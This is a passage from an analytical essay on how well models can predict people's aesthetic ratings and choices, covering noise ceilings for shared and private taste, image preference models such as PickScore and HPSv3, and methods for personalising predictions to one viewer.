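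Correlating one person's ratings with the average of everyone else's is a more direct way to estimate the ceiling for a population score. That average is close to the best population score available, so the correlation approximates √*s*. Bruder and colleagues calculated this correlation as 0.31 for artworks and 0.85 for faces, values further apart than any of the population ceilings in the table. For art, at least, the low ceiling doesn't depend on the assumed noise.

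Ordinary correlations between raters give the same quantities. Under this model, two people's ratings correlate at *s*, and one person's first and second ratings correlate at *s* + *p*. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both correlations for ratings of unfamiliar faces. When people rated gender, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so they had almost no private standard. For dominance, the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.37.

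*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) used beauty ratings of 900 varied photographs from 757 people, and repeated ratings from another 59. It attributed 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise. But it obtained these shares by squaring the correlations between ratings, and under the model used here, the correlation between two people's ratings is already the shared fraction. That correlation averaged 0.40, so shared taste would account for about 40% of the variance and private taste for only slightly more, a little under 50%. The larger estimate for shared taste is also supported by another result in the paper, that a photograph's average rating alone explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings.

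### The same limit in pairwise choices

If viewers choosing between two items split 70 to 30, a model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 70% of their choices. Over many pairs, its maximum accuracy is the average size of the majority. If half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half 55 to 45, the model can match at most 72.5% of individual choices.

The ceilings on predicting ratings also limit how well a model can predict choices. If scores and ratings follow normal distributions, a score that correlates at *r* with a person's ratings picks the item she rates higher with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Correlations of 0.39, 0.60, and 0.77 give probabilities of 63%, 70%, and 78%. So in the assumed case for abstract art, the best possible population score would mispredict more than a third of one person's choices between two random works. Even a perfect model of her would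 mispredict about a fifth, because her own choices are noisy.

Measuring the limit on prediction for a real dataset requires several votes on each pair. For *DEAR*, Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues (2025) collected such votes for 5,000 photographs. Each photograph came in six versions, five edited by photography students and one produced by Adobe's automatic settings. For each of the 15 possible pairs, 25 people chose the left version, the right version or neither. Both versions show the same scene, so the votes concern colour, contrast and similar choices. Votes on many pairs split almost evenly, and the most successful editor won only 57.9% of comparisons.

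Plohotnuk and colleagues estimated a ceiling on accuracy by drawing new sets of votes at random from the recorded ones and found that the majority stayed the same for 89.6% of pairs. Their best model matched the majority on 81% of test pairs, so it still had room to improve. But 89.6% is the ceiling for predicting the majority of 25 people, and the ceiling for predicting one viewer is lower. Suppose again that the public splits 70 to 30 over a pair. A model that always picks the more popular version will match the majority of 25 random voters about 98% of the time, but a single random voter only 70% of the time.

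The researchers also modelled their most active participant, who had cast 7,678 votes. A simple regression on the editing settings and basic image features matched the majority on 76% of pairs. The same kind of regression, fitted to this participant's votes, matched 71% of them, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the personal model had far less data. It was still better at identifying this person's favourite among the six versions (59%, against 52% for the crowd's favourite). Plohotnuk and colleagues suggest that individuals are sure about what they like best and least, and indifferent to the rest.

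Most preference datasets don't allow this kind of calculation. In Pick-a-Pic, one user typically judged each pair, so nobody knows how much other users would have disagreed about it. PickScore's 70.5% accuracy could be far below the highest accuracy a single population score could reach, or very close to it.

### Why an average is easier to predict

Researchers often test a model against average ratings instead of individual ones. When they average over more people, private taste and noise increasingly cancel out, because one person's unusual liking for a picture offsets another's dislike. General appeal doesn't cancel, so the average comes to consist almost entirely of shared taste. With *n* raters, the highest possible correlation between a population score and the average rating is

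√(*ns* / (*ns* + 1 − *s*)).

In the assumed case for abstract art, where *s* = 0.15, the best possible model correlates at 0.39 with one person's rating, at 0.80 with the average of 10 people, at 0.90 with the average of 25 and at 0.97 with the average of 100. The model gives the same pictures the same scores in every case. The correlation rises because more people's ratings are averaged, not because the model predicts any one person's rating better.

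Hönekopp criticised research on attractive faces for a related mistake. Experts had reported high values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable an average rating is, and had given the impression that standards of beauty are largely shared. But alpha rises with the number of raters, even if they agree only weakly. In the study by Leder and colleagues, alpha was 0.92 for abstract art, although two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. The formula for alpha gives 0.92 for about 47 raters who agree that weakly. For the voices, alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95, despite private shares of 59% to 75%. Brielmann and Pelli found that the average ratings from two random halves of their participants correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at about 0.40.

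Whether the average is a suitable target depends on what the model is for. A railway company choosing one picture for a station wall wants to please as many passengers as it can, so a model that predicts the average rating well is the right tool. The person who asks for a harbour at dusk wants a picture she will like. A model's predictions can have a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings of 100 people but 0.39 with her own, and only a model that has learned something about her can predict her ratings better.

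## How preference models are built and how well they predict

Developers build a preference model by collecting people's judgements of items, converting each item into a list of numbers with a network already trained for another purpose, fitting a function that turns those numbers into a score, and testing the score on judgements left out of the fitting.

The borrowed network, or *encoder*, does most of the image processing, converting the picture into numbers. Many image preference models use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, so pictures with similar content get similar numbers. Newer ones start from a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about pictures in words. Developers replace the part that produces words with a small network that produces a single score.

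### Fitting the score

When judges have given ratings, the usual method is regression on each item's average. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, did this for 900 photographs that people had rated for beauty and for the feelings they aroused. They reduced the longest encodings to 5,830 numbers per photograph, then looked for the weights *w* that make

Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + λ|*w*|²

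as small as possible. Here *x* is a photograph's list of numbers, *w*·*x* is its predicted rating and *y* is the average rating people gave it. With more weights than photographs, a computer could reproduce all 900 ratings exactly and still fail on the next picture, so the second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. To test the result, the researchers fitted the weights to 899 photographs, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph.

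For choices between two items, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where *r* is the score. This is the formula that PickScore uses, rewritten to show that only the gap between the scores matters. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given it.

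Suppose the model currently scores picture A at 1.2 and picture B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a voter picks A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. The penalty is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the voter picks A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if she picks B. A vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model gave to B, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.69. If 69 of 100 voters choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8.

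Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the votes equally well. In most datasets both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, and then the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer could add 5 to the score of every harbour and subtract 3 from every portrait without changing the prediction for any such pair. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that developers train these models on pairs but then use them to score one image at a time. A rule such as "discard everything below 6" therefore relies on a zero point that the votes don't determine. Regression doesn't have this problem, because a predicted rating of 5 is wrong if people's average rating is 3.

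### From rated photographs to millions of votes

Earlier models learned from ratings. AVA, a collection of photographs from an online photography community, includes ratings from many people for each picture. In 2017 Google researchers used such data to train NIMA, which predicts the distribution of a picture's ratings as well as their average. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann released in 2022, is a small network on top of CLIP. It takes only the picture as input, so its score can't reflect whether the picture fits a prompt.

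From 2023, developers of image generators turned to pairwise choices and to models that take the prompt as input along with the image. ImageReward uses the encoder BLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and tested the older models alongside their own. The table gives each model's accuracy on test pairs from its own dataset, and the agreement between humans where available.

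| Model | Who judged | Pairs in the dataset | Accuracy on its own test pairs | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 137,000 | 65.1% | None given in Ma and colleagues' comparison |
| PickScore | Users judging images for their own prompts | 584,000 | 70.5% | 68.0% (annotators guessing the users' choices) |
| HPSv2 | Annotators, 10 per image | 798,000 | 83.3% | 59.9% ("convergence") |
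| HPSv3 | Screened annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 76.5% ("convergence") |

The accuracies depend as much on the test pairs as on the models. PickScore matched 79.8% of the choices in HPSv2's test set, 65.6% in HPSv3's and 61.6% in ImageReward's. The LAION-type predictor, which doesn't see the prompts, matched 76.8% in HPSv2's test set, more than the ImageReward model's 74.0%, but only 56.8% in PickScore's. Many of the pairs in HPSv2's test set must therefore differ in some general quality that is visible without the prompt. General quality alone predicted little about which image PickScore's users would choose.

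None of the eight models that Ma and colleagues compared scored above 67.5% on ImageReward's test set, although the later ones were trained on several times as many choices. The models may be missing something, or the judgements may be too noisy for any model to do much better.

### What agreement between humans means here

HPSv3's accuracy of 76.9% can't be compared directly with its annotators' convergence of 76.5%, because the two figures measure different things. Ma and colleagues give no formula for convergence in the main text. It is plausibly the chance that two annotators choose the same picture, which would be 50% if they chose at random. It can't be the average size of the majority, because ten people choosing at random would put an average of 62% of their votes on the larger side, more than the 59.9% reported for HPSv2's annotators. If convergence is the chance that two annotators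 agree, a single score per picture could match at most 72% of individual choices in HPSv2's dataset and 86% in HPSv3's. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% exceeds the 72% limit, so on this reading its test labels must be group verdicts or come from unusually clear pairs.

The researchers also chose annotators partly for their agreement with professional artists. Twenty artists first judged 600 pairs, with 80% agreement, and each candidate then had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who sided with the artists 70% of the time would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing. The test screens out careless annotators, but also people who looked carefully and had different preferences. For training, Ma and colleagues then kept only the annotated pairs on which agreement exceeded 95% (elsewhere the paper gives 90%). Pairs that divided the annotators are therefore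 missing from this part of the training data, and a wide gap between two HPSv3 scores does not predict how the public would split.

The choice of pictures also depended on an earlier model's scores. Ma and colleagues wanted real photographs to represent the top of the quality range, so they ran an aesthetic predictor on photographs from the internet and kept the top-scoring 10% in each category, 57,759 in all. People then compared these with generated images. Their votes could correct the predictor's ranking of the selected photographs, but could not restore any that had been excluded.

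HPSv3 modifies the standard Bradley-Terry model by giving each picture an average score and a spread instead of a single score. It computes the probability of a choice by averaging over both pictures' possible scores. This is meant to represent uncertainty about hard pairs, but it raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%. The encoder made far more difference, as the same training with CLIP in place of the vision-language model gave 63.5%.

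Preference models are much better at ranking generators than at predicting single choices. Ma and colleagues ranked a set of generators by average HPSv3 score, and the ranking correlated at 0.94 with one based on human judgements. The correlation was 0.81 for PickScore and 0.76 for the prompt-blind aesthetic predictor, even though these two had matched only 65.6% and 59.9% of the choices in the same dataset. Averaging over thousands of pictures cancels the errors on single pictures, so a developer can learn a lot about which of two generators people prefer from a score that often misjudges individual pairs.

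### Preference models in 2026

Ban and colleagues built their Arena model from roughly four times as many votes as HPSv3's dataset contains. Visitors cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators, and the researchers removed careless voters before training. They also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise to them. Attaching the same vote to lighter and darker copies of a picture gives the model less opportunity to learn to score images higher for being brighter.

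Other developers have moved away from models that output only a number. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons in words about the images it judges. On three benchmarks it outperformed all the open score-only models and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose systems from 2025. General systems can therefore now match or beat specialised preference models at predicting which image people chose. *RubricRM* (2026) tests its own model against newer general systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that the text-to-image part of MMRB2, one of the three benchmarks, has 1,000 pairs. With that many pairs, chance alone can move an accuracy near 70% by almost three points either way, so small leads on this benchmark may be due to chance.

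These results don't show that general systems judge beauty better. People who choose between two images usually care whether the image matches the prompt, so a system that is good at matching images to text has an advantage even if it judges beauty poorly. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* separates the two abilities by keeping the image fixed. The model has to pick which of two captions is true of the image, such as whether a cup is on the left or the right, so differences in attractiveness can't help. On one test of object position, PickScore was right 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, but a related vision-language model without preference training reached 97.0%. On ImageReward's test pairs the order was reversed, with 66.8% for HPSv3 and 56.6% for the model without preference training.

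Training on preferences therefore seems to make a model better at predicting choices and worse at reading pictures. Part of the apparent loss may be a difference between two generations of base model, because the comparison treats Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL. But the researchers also trained a third model on ImageReward's data, and it lost ability in the same way. They attribute the loss to the data, because the two images in an ordinary pair differ in style, faults and how well they match the prompt all at once, and a model can predict most votes from the style and faults alone. When they mixed in pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt, both abilities improved.

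*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a test on 54,170 image pairs from four datasets, in which some models scored the images only after the researchers had added heavy noise. A combined score that they read from inside the generator FLUX.1-dev still picked the preferred image 70% of the time on average. Probably only broad layout and colour survive that much noise, so a large part of the preference recorded in these datasets may be predictable from them, without any detail.

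### What the features reveal

In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) built a much simpler model to find out which properties of a picture its score depends on, because millions of votes don't show this. Seven people in a laboratory each rated how much they liked 1,001 paintings, mostly cubist, impressionist, abstract or colour-field works, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each. Software measured low-level properties such as hue contrast, blur and the size of the largest region. Thirteen people with experience of art judged how concrete, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive each painting was. The model predicted liking as a weighted sum of thirteen features, nine low-level and four judged by people.

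Weights fitted to one group's ratings also predicted the ratings of people outside it. The low-level features predicted these ratings even without the other four, though less well. Weights fitted to 382 people's ratings of photographs from AVA also predicted other people's liking of paintings, which makes it unlikely that the model had only learned which art movements are popular. The researchers then retrained the last three layers of an object-recognition network to predict average liking, and looked for the same features inside it. Simple features such as average saturation were easiest to recover from the early layers, and concreteness from the later ones, although the network had not been trained to identify either.

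Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) write in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* that features of this kind predicted about 20% of the variance in ratings of art, and a deep network predicted 16.4%. They argue that this is the theoretical limit because properties of the image can explain only the taste that people share.

That argument holds for a model that gives everybody the same score, but not for one with separate weights for each person. If one viewer loves concreteness in a painting and another hates it, the same feature predicts both their ratings, with weights of opposite sign. Iigaya and colleagues found such differences when they fitted weights to each online participant. Of these participants, 78% preferred concrete scenes and impressionism, 15% leaned towards abstract art and colour fields, and 7% liked dynamic pictures such as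 cubist ones. Some private taste therefore depends on measurable features. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the rest may come from a painting's meaning, the viewer's past experiences and other personal traits.

Conwell and colleagues dispensed with hand-picked features. They took 180 existing vision networks, almost none of which had learned anything from people's feelings, and fitted the regression described above to every layer. Their main measure is the share of *explainable variance*, which compares a model's accuracy with the noise ceiling for the group's average:

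explainable variance explained = (correlation of prediction with average rating)² / (correlation between two halves of the raters)².

For beauty in the 900 photographs, the object-recognition networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.746 with the average ratings. The average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.989, so the networks explained 57% of the explainable variance. Across all types of rating and both sets of pictures, these networks explained 53.5% on average, and the best purely visual network explained 72.9%.

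Untrained networks did far worse than trained ones, so the predictions depend on what the networks learned from other pictures. The deepest layers, which carry information about objects and scenes, predicted best. Features that predicted beauty in one kind of picture often didn't predict it in another. Weights fitted to landscapes in one collection predicted ratings of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46, but weights fitted to faces predicted almost nothing in the other collection (0.055). In the second collection, faces were the easiest category to predict (0.88) and art the hardest (0.45), which fits with people agreeing more about faces than about art.

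The best version of CLIP explained 87.0%, more than any purely visual network. Conwell and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because CLIP learned from people's captions for their pictures, and a caption may call a sunset beautiful. CLIP may therefore have already learned from reports of feeling. The same caution applies to the preference models that developers build on CLIP, which may have picked up the taste of caption writers before they were trained on any votes.

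All these figures concern group averages. When the researchers refitted the weights to one person at a time, the mean correlation for beauty fell to 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance in that person's ratings. Individual correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.67, and people whose ratings resembled the group's were easier to predict (r = 0.68). Everyone had rated about the same number of pictures, so unequal amounts of data can't explain this. Carelessness might, because a person who clicks at random is both hard to predict and out of line with the group. The finding is good evidence of which people such models serve badly, but it doesn't show how many of them have unusual taste and how many were just inconsistent.

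### From reports of feeling to feeling

Conwell and colleagues argue that perception may contribute more to feeling than many psychological theories suggest. Their reason is that these vision networks can predict most of the explainable part of people's average response, despite having no body and no thoughts about what they are shown.

Networks trained only on images hold enough information for a weighted sum to predict people's average rating, but the weights must be learned from human ratings. Zhang and Kreiman make this point in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine* about similar work by Iigaya's team, whose network also needed human examples to learn what people like.

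This is weaker evidence about how feelings arise. If a network can tell bears from sofas, the regression can learn that people report alarm at photographs of bears, even if the alarm comes entirely from what people know about bears. Conwell and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that networks trained without any category labels predicted feelings just as well as networks trained with them (average correlations of 0.688 and 0.685). But they accept that such networks may sort pictures into categories anyway. Their result shows that the cause of the average response is visible in the picture, but not how much thought and bodily reaction come between the picture and the feeling.

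In the rival theory of constructed emotion, as *Seeing Through Feeling* describes it, people build emotions from bodily signals, the situation and learned concepts, with the image as one input among several. This theory is consistent with the high correlations, because people with similar bodies and concepts will tend to build similar emotions from the same photograph, and the average across hundreds of them will be predictable from the photograph alone.

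Brain scans make it more plausible that the model resembles something people do when they judge a painting. Iigaya and colleagues had six people rate about 1,000 paintings each in a scanner. Early visual areas mostly tracked the low-level features, later ones increasingly tracked the high-level ones, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with liking. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* that parietal and prefrontal areas combine these features into an overall value. But the scans show brain activity that accompanies a rating, and a person can work out how much she likes a painting without being much moved by it.

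*The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes images generated to match a model's predictions of pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Observers recognised the images as pleasant or unpleasant, and the article takes this as proof that the visual system itself contains emotional information. But people can recognise that a picture is pleasant without feeling pleasure. Better evidence would follow the experience as it unfolds, as *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* does with continuous ratings of beauty during two films. Simple visual features predicted the ratings even of viewers whose data had not been used to fit the model, though less well for the artistic film *Loving Vincent*. Continuous ratings are closer to the experience than a single verdict at the end, although they are still self-reports.

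A stricter test is whether a model's score changes when the viewer's experience changes but the picture stays the same. A model that takes only the picture as input must fail this test, because it gives a picture the same score regardless of the label beside it or how often the viewer has seen it. Vessel and colleagues tested a related case with 45 people. They took photographs connected with each participant's memories, interests and identity and used a neural network to repaint them in the style of existing artworks. Participants rated the pictures made for them as more appealing than matched pictures made for someone else, and about as appealing as real art. A model that ignores the viewer would give each picture the same score for every participant.

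## Modelling one person's taste

A developer who wants to predict one person's taste usually has very little information about her, perhaps ten ratings she gave when she signed up. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (Chen, Strafforello and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to fit a model to people's average ratings and then adapt it to one person.

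### Correcting the average

Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, show how a few ratings can correct an average. Their method turns each picture into 390 numbers, using six vision-language models and three image encoders, and predicts a rating as a weighted sum of those numbers. They first fit separate weights to each of 219 other raters. The average of these weights, *μ*, serves as the population model, and a covariance matrix, *C*, records which weights vary between raters and which tend to vary together. For a new person, they choose the weights *w* that make

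Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² / *σ*² + (*w* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*w* − *μ*)

as small as possible. Here *x* is a picture's list of numbers, *y* is her rating of it and *σ*² is the variance of the noise in ratings. The first term grows when the weights fit her ratings badly, and the second grows when the weights would be unusual among the other raters. If she hasn't rated anything, the answer is *μ*.

Suppose raters who like muted colours also tend to like empty landscapes. When a new person gives a muted still life a high rating, the model also raises the ratings it predicts she will give empty landscapes. If she likes muted colours but hates empty landscapes, the model can still learn this, but it needs more of her ratings because few other people combine those tastes.

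Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on PARA, a set of 31,220 photographs, using a benchmark from Ryu and Yanaka's *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026). They ran a similar test on LAPIS, a set of 11,723 artworks. The table gives the average rank correlation between a person's predicted and actual ratings of new pictures, where 1 means both ratings put the pictures in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The "unusual raters" are the 50 people in the benchmark who agree least with the crowd.

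| Ratings used | Photographs | Photographs, unusual raters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's only | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| Other people's and 10 of her own | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| Other people's and 100 of her own | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| 10 of her own only | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| 100 of her own only | 0.606 | 0.464 | 0.554 |

Adding ten of a person's own ratings to a model trained on other people's ratings improves its predictions for photographs by almost nothing, because most raters in the PARA dataset have tastes close to the average. The ten ratings help much more with artworks, where people's tastes differ more. Without other people's ratings, ten from one person are too few to build a useful model of their taste in either.

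Conwell and colleagues left open whether people who are hard to predict have unusual taste or just answer inconsistently. If the unusual raters were merely inconsistent, their earlier ratings would not help predict their later ones. But a hundred of their earlier ratings raise the correlation by 0.067, nearly twice the gain for the main group, so at least part of their disagreement with the crowd is stable taste.

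Another option is to fine-tune a whole network on one person's ratings. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) first trains on other people's ratings, then fine-tunes on 100 ratings from each user. Jadhav and colleagues report that one such network scored 0.739 on PARA photographs with 100 personal ratings, compared with 0.678 for their own method in a similar test. But when Ryu and Yanaka trained that network on photographs and tested it on artworks, it scored only 0.206.

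### Types of viewer

Developers can also assign a new user to a group with similar taste. *PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adds up three scores for each retouched portrait: one for everybody, one for the user's type and one for the individual. Twenty-five volunteers ranked three professional retouchings of each of 1,000 portraits, under five aesthetic styles that served as the types. The researchers then tested the model on six of the volunteers and 200 portraits, both kept out of training.

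The score for everybody correctly predicted the preferred version in 71.83% of pairs. Adding the score for the right type raised this to 72.83%, and adding the score for a wrong type lowered it to 69.92%. Adding an individual score fitted to 50 of the user's own rankings, each giving three pairs from three versions, improved accuracy by only a further 0.11 points. A less cautious method of fitting the individual score to the same rankings made predictions worse. Types helped more than individual corrections here, but if the volunteers followed the styles when they ranked the portraits, the task offered little individual taste to learn.

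*Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) saves effort in modelling a new user's taste by drawing on users with similar taste and looking for the pictures whose ratings are most informative.

Some models also use attributes of the person, such as demographic details or personality. Goree's *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* gives a reason to doubt that these help much. He and two colleagues showed about 200 people 100 pairs of photographs each and asked which they enjoyed more. An existing dataset's quality labels matched more than 55% of some people's choices and less than 30% of others', and factors such as gender and education did not explain who disagreed with the labels. However, with only 100 pairs per person, chance alone could spread the match rates of 200 people over about 25 percentage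 points, and no personal attribute would predict that variation.

In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall connect personalisation from a few examples to Kant's idea of a disinterested judgement. A developer who treats the average rating as a picture's true quality, and each person's departure from it as something to explain, assumes that the average is neutral. Feminist critics of Kant reply that no viewpoint on art is neutral and that any standard is closer to some people's taste than to others'. This criticism also applies to the method of Jadhav and colleagues. Their model moves away from the average as a person rates more pictures, but they acknowledge that it works worst for people who resemble none of the earlier raters.

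### Describing a person's taste in words

People can rate a photograph, and they can also explain what they look for in one. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested whether such explanations improve predictions of people's ratings. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated 300 PARA photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs covered portraits, animals, scenes, buildings and plants, and equal numbers came from the low, middle and high parts of the range of average ratings.

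Each participant then answered 35 questions in a text chat in Japanese. One language-model agent asked the questions while another analysed the answers and suggested what to follow up. The questions covered the subjects and stories people liked in pictures, whether an image had ever given them goosebumps, and what they were drawn to outside pictures.

The researchers held out 45 of each person's photographs for testing and used the other 255 to build the predictor:

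1. They trained an image network on PARA's average ratings and fine-tuned it on the participant's own.
2. A language model examined photographs that a trial model had predicted badly, along with notes from the interview, and proposed new features in words. One feature might be how strongly a photograph suggests solitude.
3. Another language model scored how well each feature applied to each photograph.
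4. A final model, built from decision trees, combined these scores with the image network's prediction.

The full system's predictions missed the held-out ratings by 0.549 points on average, against 0.561 for the image network alone. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but tiny, an average improvement of 2.3%. The improvement was larger for the 59 of the 1,350 held-out ratings that were 5s, where the system's error was 21% smaller on average. Abe and colleagues conclude that features with meaning matter most for pictures people love. That may be right, but looking only at photographs rated 5 favours any predictor that tends to predict higher scores.

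The interview contributed very little. When the researchers removed it, the error rose to 0.552, and the advantage over the image network was no longer significant (p = 0.13). The two versions differ by only 0.003 points, and the researchers don't test that difference directly, though they say the result confirms the interview's "crucial role". When they left out the image network's prediction, the error was 0.619 with the interview and 0.616 without it, both worse than the image network alone. Participants still gave the interview an average of more than 6 out of 7 when asked whether it had helped them understand their own preferences.

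### People predicting each other's taste

Abe and colleagues also had each participant predict the ratings of five others. For each person, the participant saw 255 of that person's ratings and a summary of their interview, wrote down what they thought the person liked, and then guessed the 45 held-out ratings. These guesses had larger errors on average than any other predictions in the study, including those made from the average rating of the other 29 participants, which used no information about the person's own taste. The paper shows the average error of the participants' guesses on a chart but doesn't print the number.

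For 22 of the 30 participants, the full system also beat the best of the five people who had predicted their ratings. The image network alone did the same for 22, so the system didn't need the interview or the language features to outperform people. Training gave the network advantages that the human predictors lacked, because it had learned from the average ratings of thousands of photographs and had adjusted its predictions to keep the average error small, which usually means avoiding extreme scores.

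The researchers think people did badly because their own taste biased their guesses. For each photograph, they calculated the predictor's error (the guess minus the other person's rating) and the difference in taste (the predictor's own rating minus the other person's). Across the 45 photographs, the two were positively correlated for all but one pair of people, which suggests that the guesses leaned towards the predictors' own ratings.

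People may well have this bias, but the calculation can't show it, because both quantities subtract the same number. If the guess, the predictor's own rating and the other person's rating were three unrelated numbers with the same spread, the two differences would still correlate at 0.5. A better test would replace the predictor's own ratings with a third participant's. If the correlation fell, the predictor's own taste would be part of the explanation.

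### Predicting a person better than her future self

More than two weeks after the first session, participants rated the 45 held-out photographs again. On average, their new ratings were further from their original ones than the predictions of the full system or the image network were. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may therefore capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

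That conclusion doesn't follow from the result, because a second rating has a built-in disadvantage. Suppose that a person has a stable value for each photograph and that every rating adds random noise with a standard deviation of *s*. A perfect predictor gives the stable value, so it misses only by the noise in the rating it is trying to match. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average miss is

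√(2/π) × *s* = 0.80*s*.

A second rating has noise of its own. The difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, so the average miss is 1.13*s*. The person therefore does 41% worse than the perfect predictor, even though her taste hasn't changed.

An imperfect predictor can also beat the second rating. If its estimates of the stable values have independent errors with a standard deviation of *b*, its average miss is 0.80√(*s*² + *b*²), which is less than 1.13*s* whenever *b* is less than *s*. Abe and colleagues plot the average difference between first and second ratings but don't give the number. If it were 0.60, for example, *s* would be 0.53, and even a perfect predictor would miss by 0.42 on average. A predictor with an average miss of 0.55 would still beat the second rating. Its errors in estimating the person's stable taste would have a standard deviation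 of 0.44, almost as large as the fluctuation in her ratings.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Participants rated the photographs again without being asked to predict their earlier ratings, which was the system's task. By then they had also given the interview, and had apparently just spent part of the second session guessing how five other people would rate the same 45 photographs. Earlier experiments found that explaining a preference and seeing a picture repeatedly can each change people's judgements, so the study itself may have caused some of the differences between participants' first and second ratings.

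Researchers would need several ratings from each period to separate noise from real change. They could ask people to rate the same photographs on two days in one week and on two days a month later, with enough time between sessions to forget their answers. Differences within a week would mostly be noise. If the average squared difference were 0.50 within a week and 0.70 across the month, the noise variance would be 0.25, and the extra 0.20 would be the average squared change in the stable values.

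Averaging repeated ratings would also make the comparison fairer. If taste hadn't changed, the mean of four later ratings would differ from an earlier rating by 0.89*s* on average, compared with 1.13*s* for a single later rating. Researchers could then fit one model to the early ratings and another to the late ones. If a person's taste had changed, each model should predict held-out ratings from its own period better than ratings from the other period.

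### Weaker results on paintings

In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic, concluding that they could not feasibly predict individual preferences with their data and methods. They used an existing dataset in which five people had rated 477 paintings, about half of them abstract, for beauty and for liking. For each rater, they trained a network on about 140 paintings and tested it on 99 others. They report correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 between predicted and actual ratings, with 0.26 to 0.40 for their best model. When they predicted the average of all five raters, the same kind of model reached 0.56 to 0.67.

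Some of this gap is expected, since averages are easier to predict. Under the assumptions used earlier for abstract art, the ceiling for a single score rises from 0.39 with one person's ratings to 0.68 with the average of five people's. But this doesn't explain all of Bethi and colleagues' results. For the beauty of representational paintings, a model trained on the average of the other four raters predicted the fifth person's ratings better (0.39) than one trained on that person's own ratings (0.34). The personal models didn't use other people's ratings, which were evidently a better guide than the person's own 140 noisy ones.

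Abe and colleagues' network did use other people's ratings, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Photographs also make the task easier. In Jadhav and colleagues' tests, other people's ratings alone gave a correlation of 0.64 for photographs and 0.42 for artworks. Abe and colleagues made sure their photographs ranged from unpopular to popular, which gives a model more shared taste to predict. Bethi and colleagues tested abstract and representational paintings separately, which probably left less variation for a model to predict.

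The amount of data matters less than Bethi and colleagues suppose. They suggest that personal models would need orders of magnitude more ratings, but Jadhav and colleagues reached 0.55 on artworks with 100 ratings from each person and none from other raters. The artworks and raters were different, but Jadhav and colleagues also used much richer features. Bethi and colleagues relied on a network trained to recognise objects, so their models could learn about taste only from the 140 ratings. If developers do need more judgements, comparisons may be faster to collect. In a small test with five people, a comparison took about 11 seconds and a rating about 27, although models trained on comparisons predicted slightly less well.

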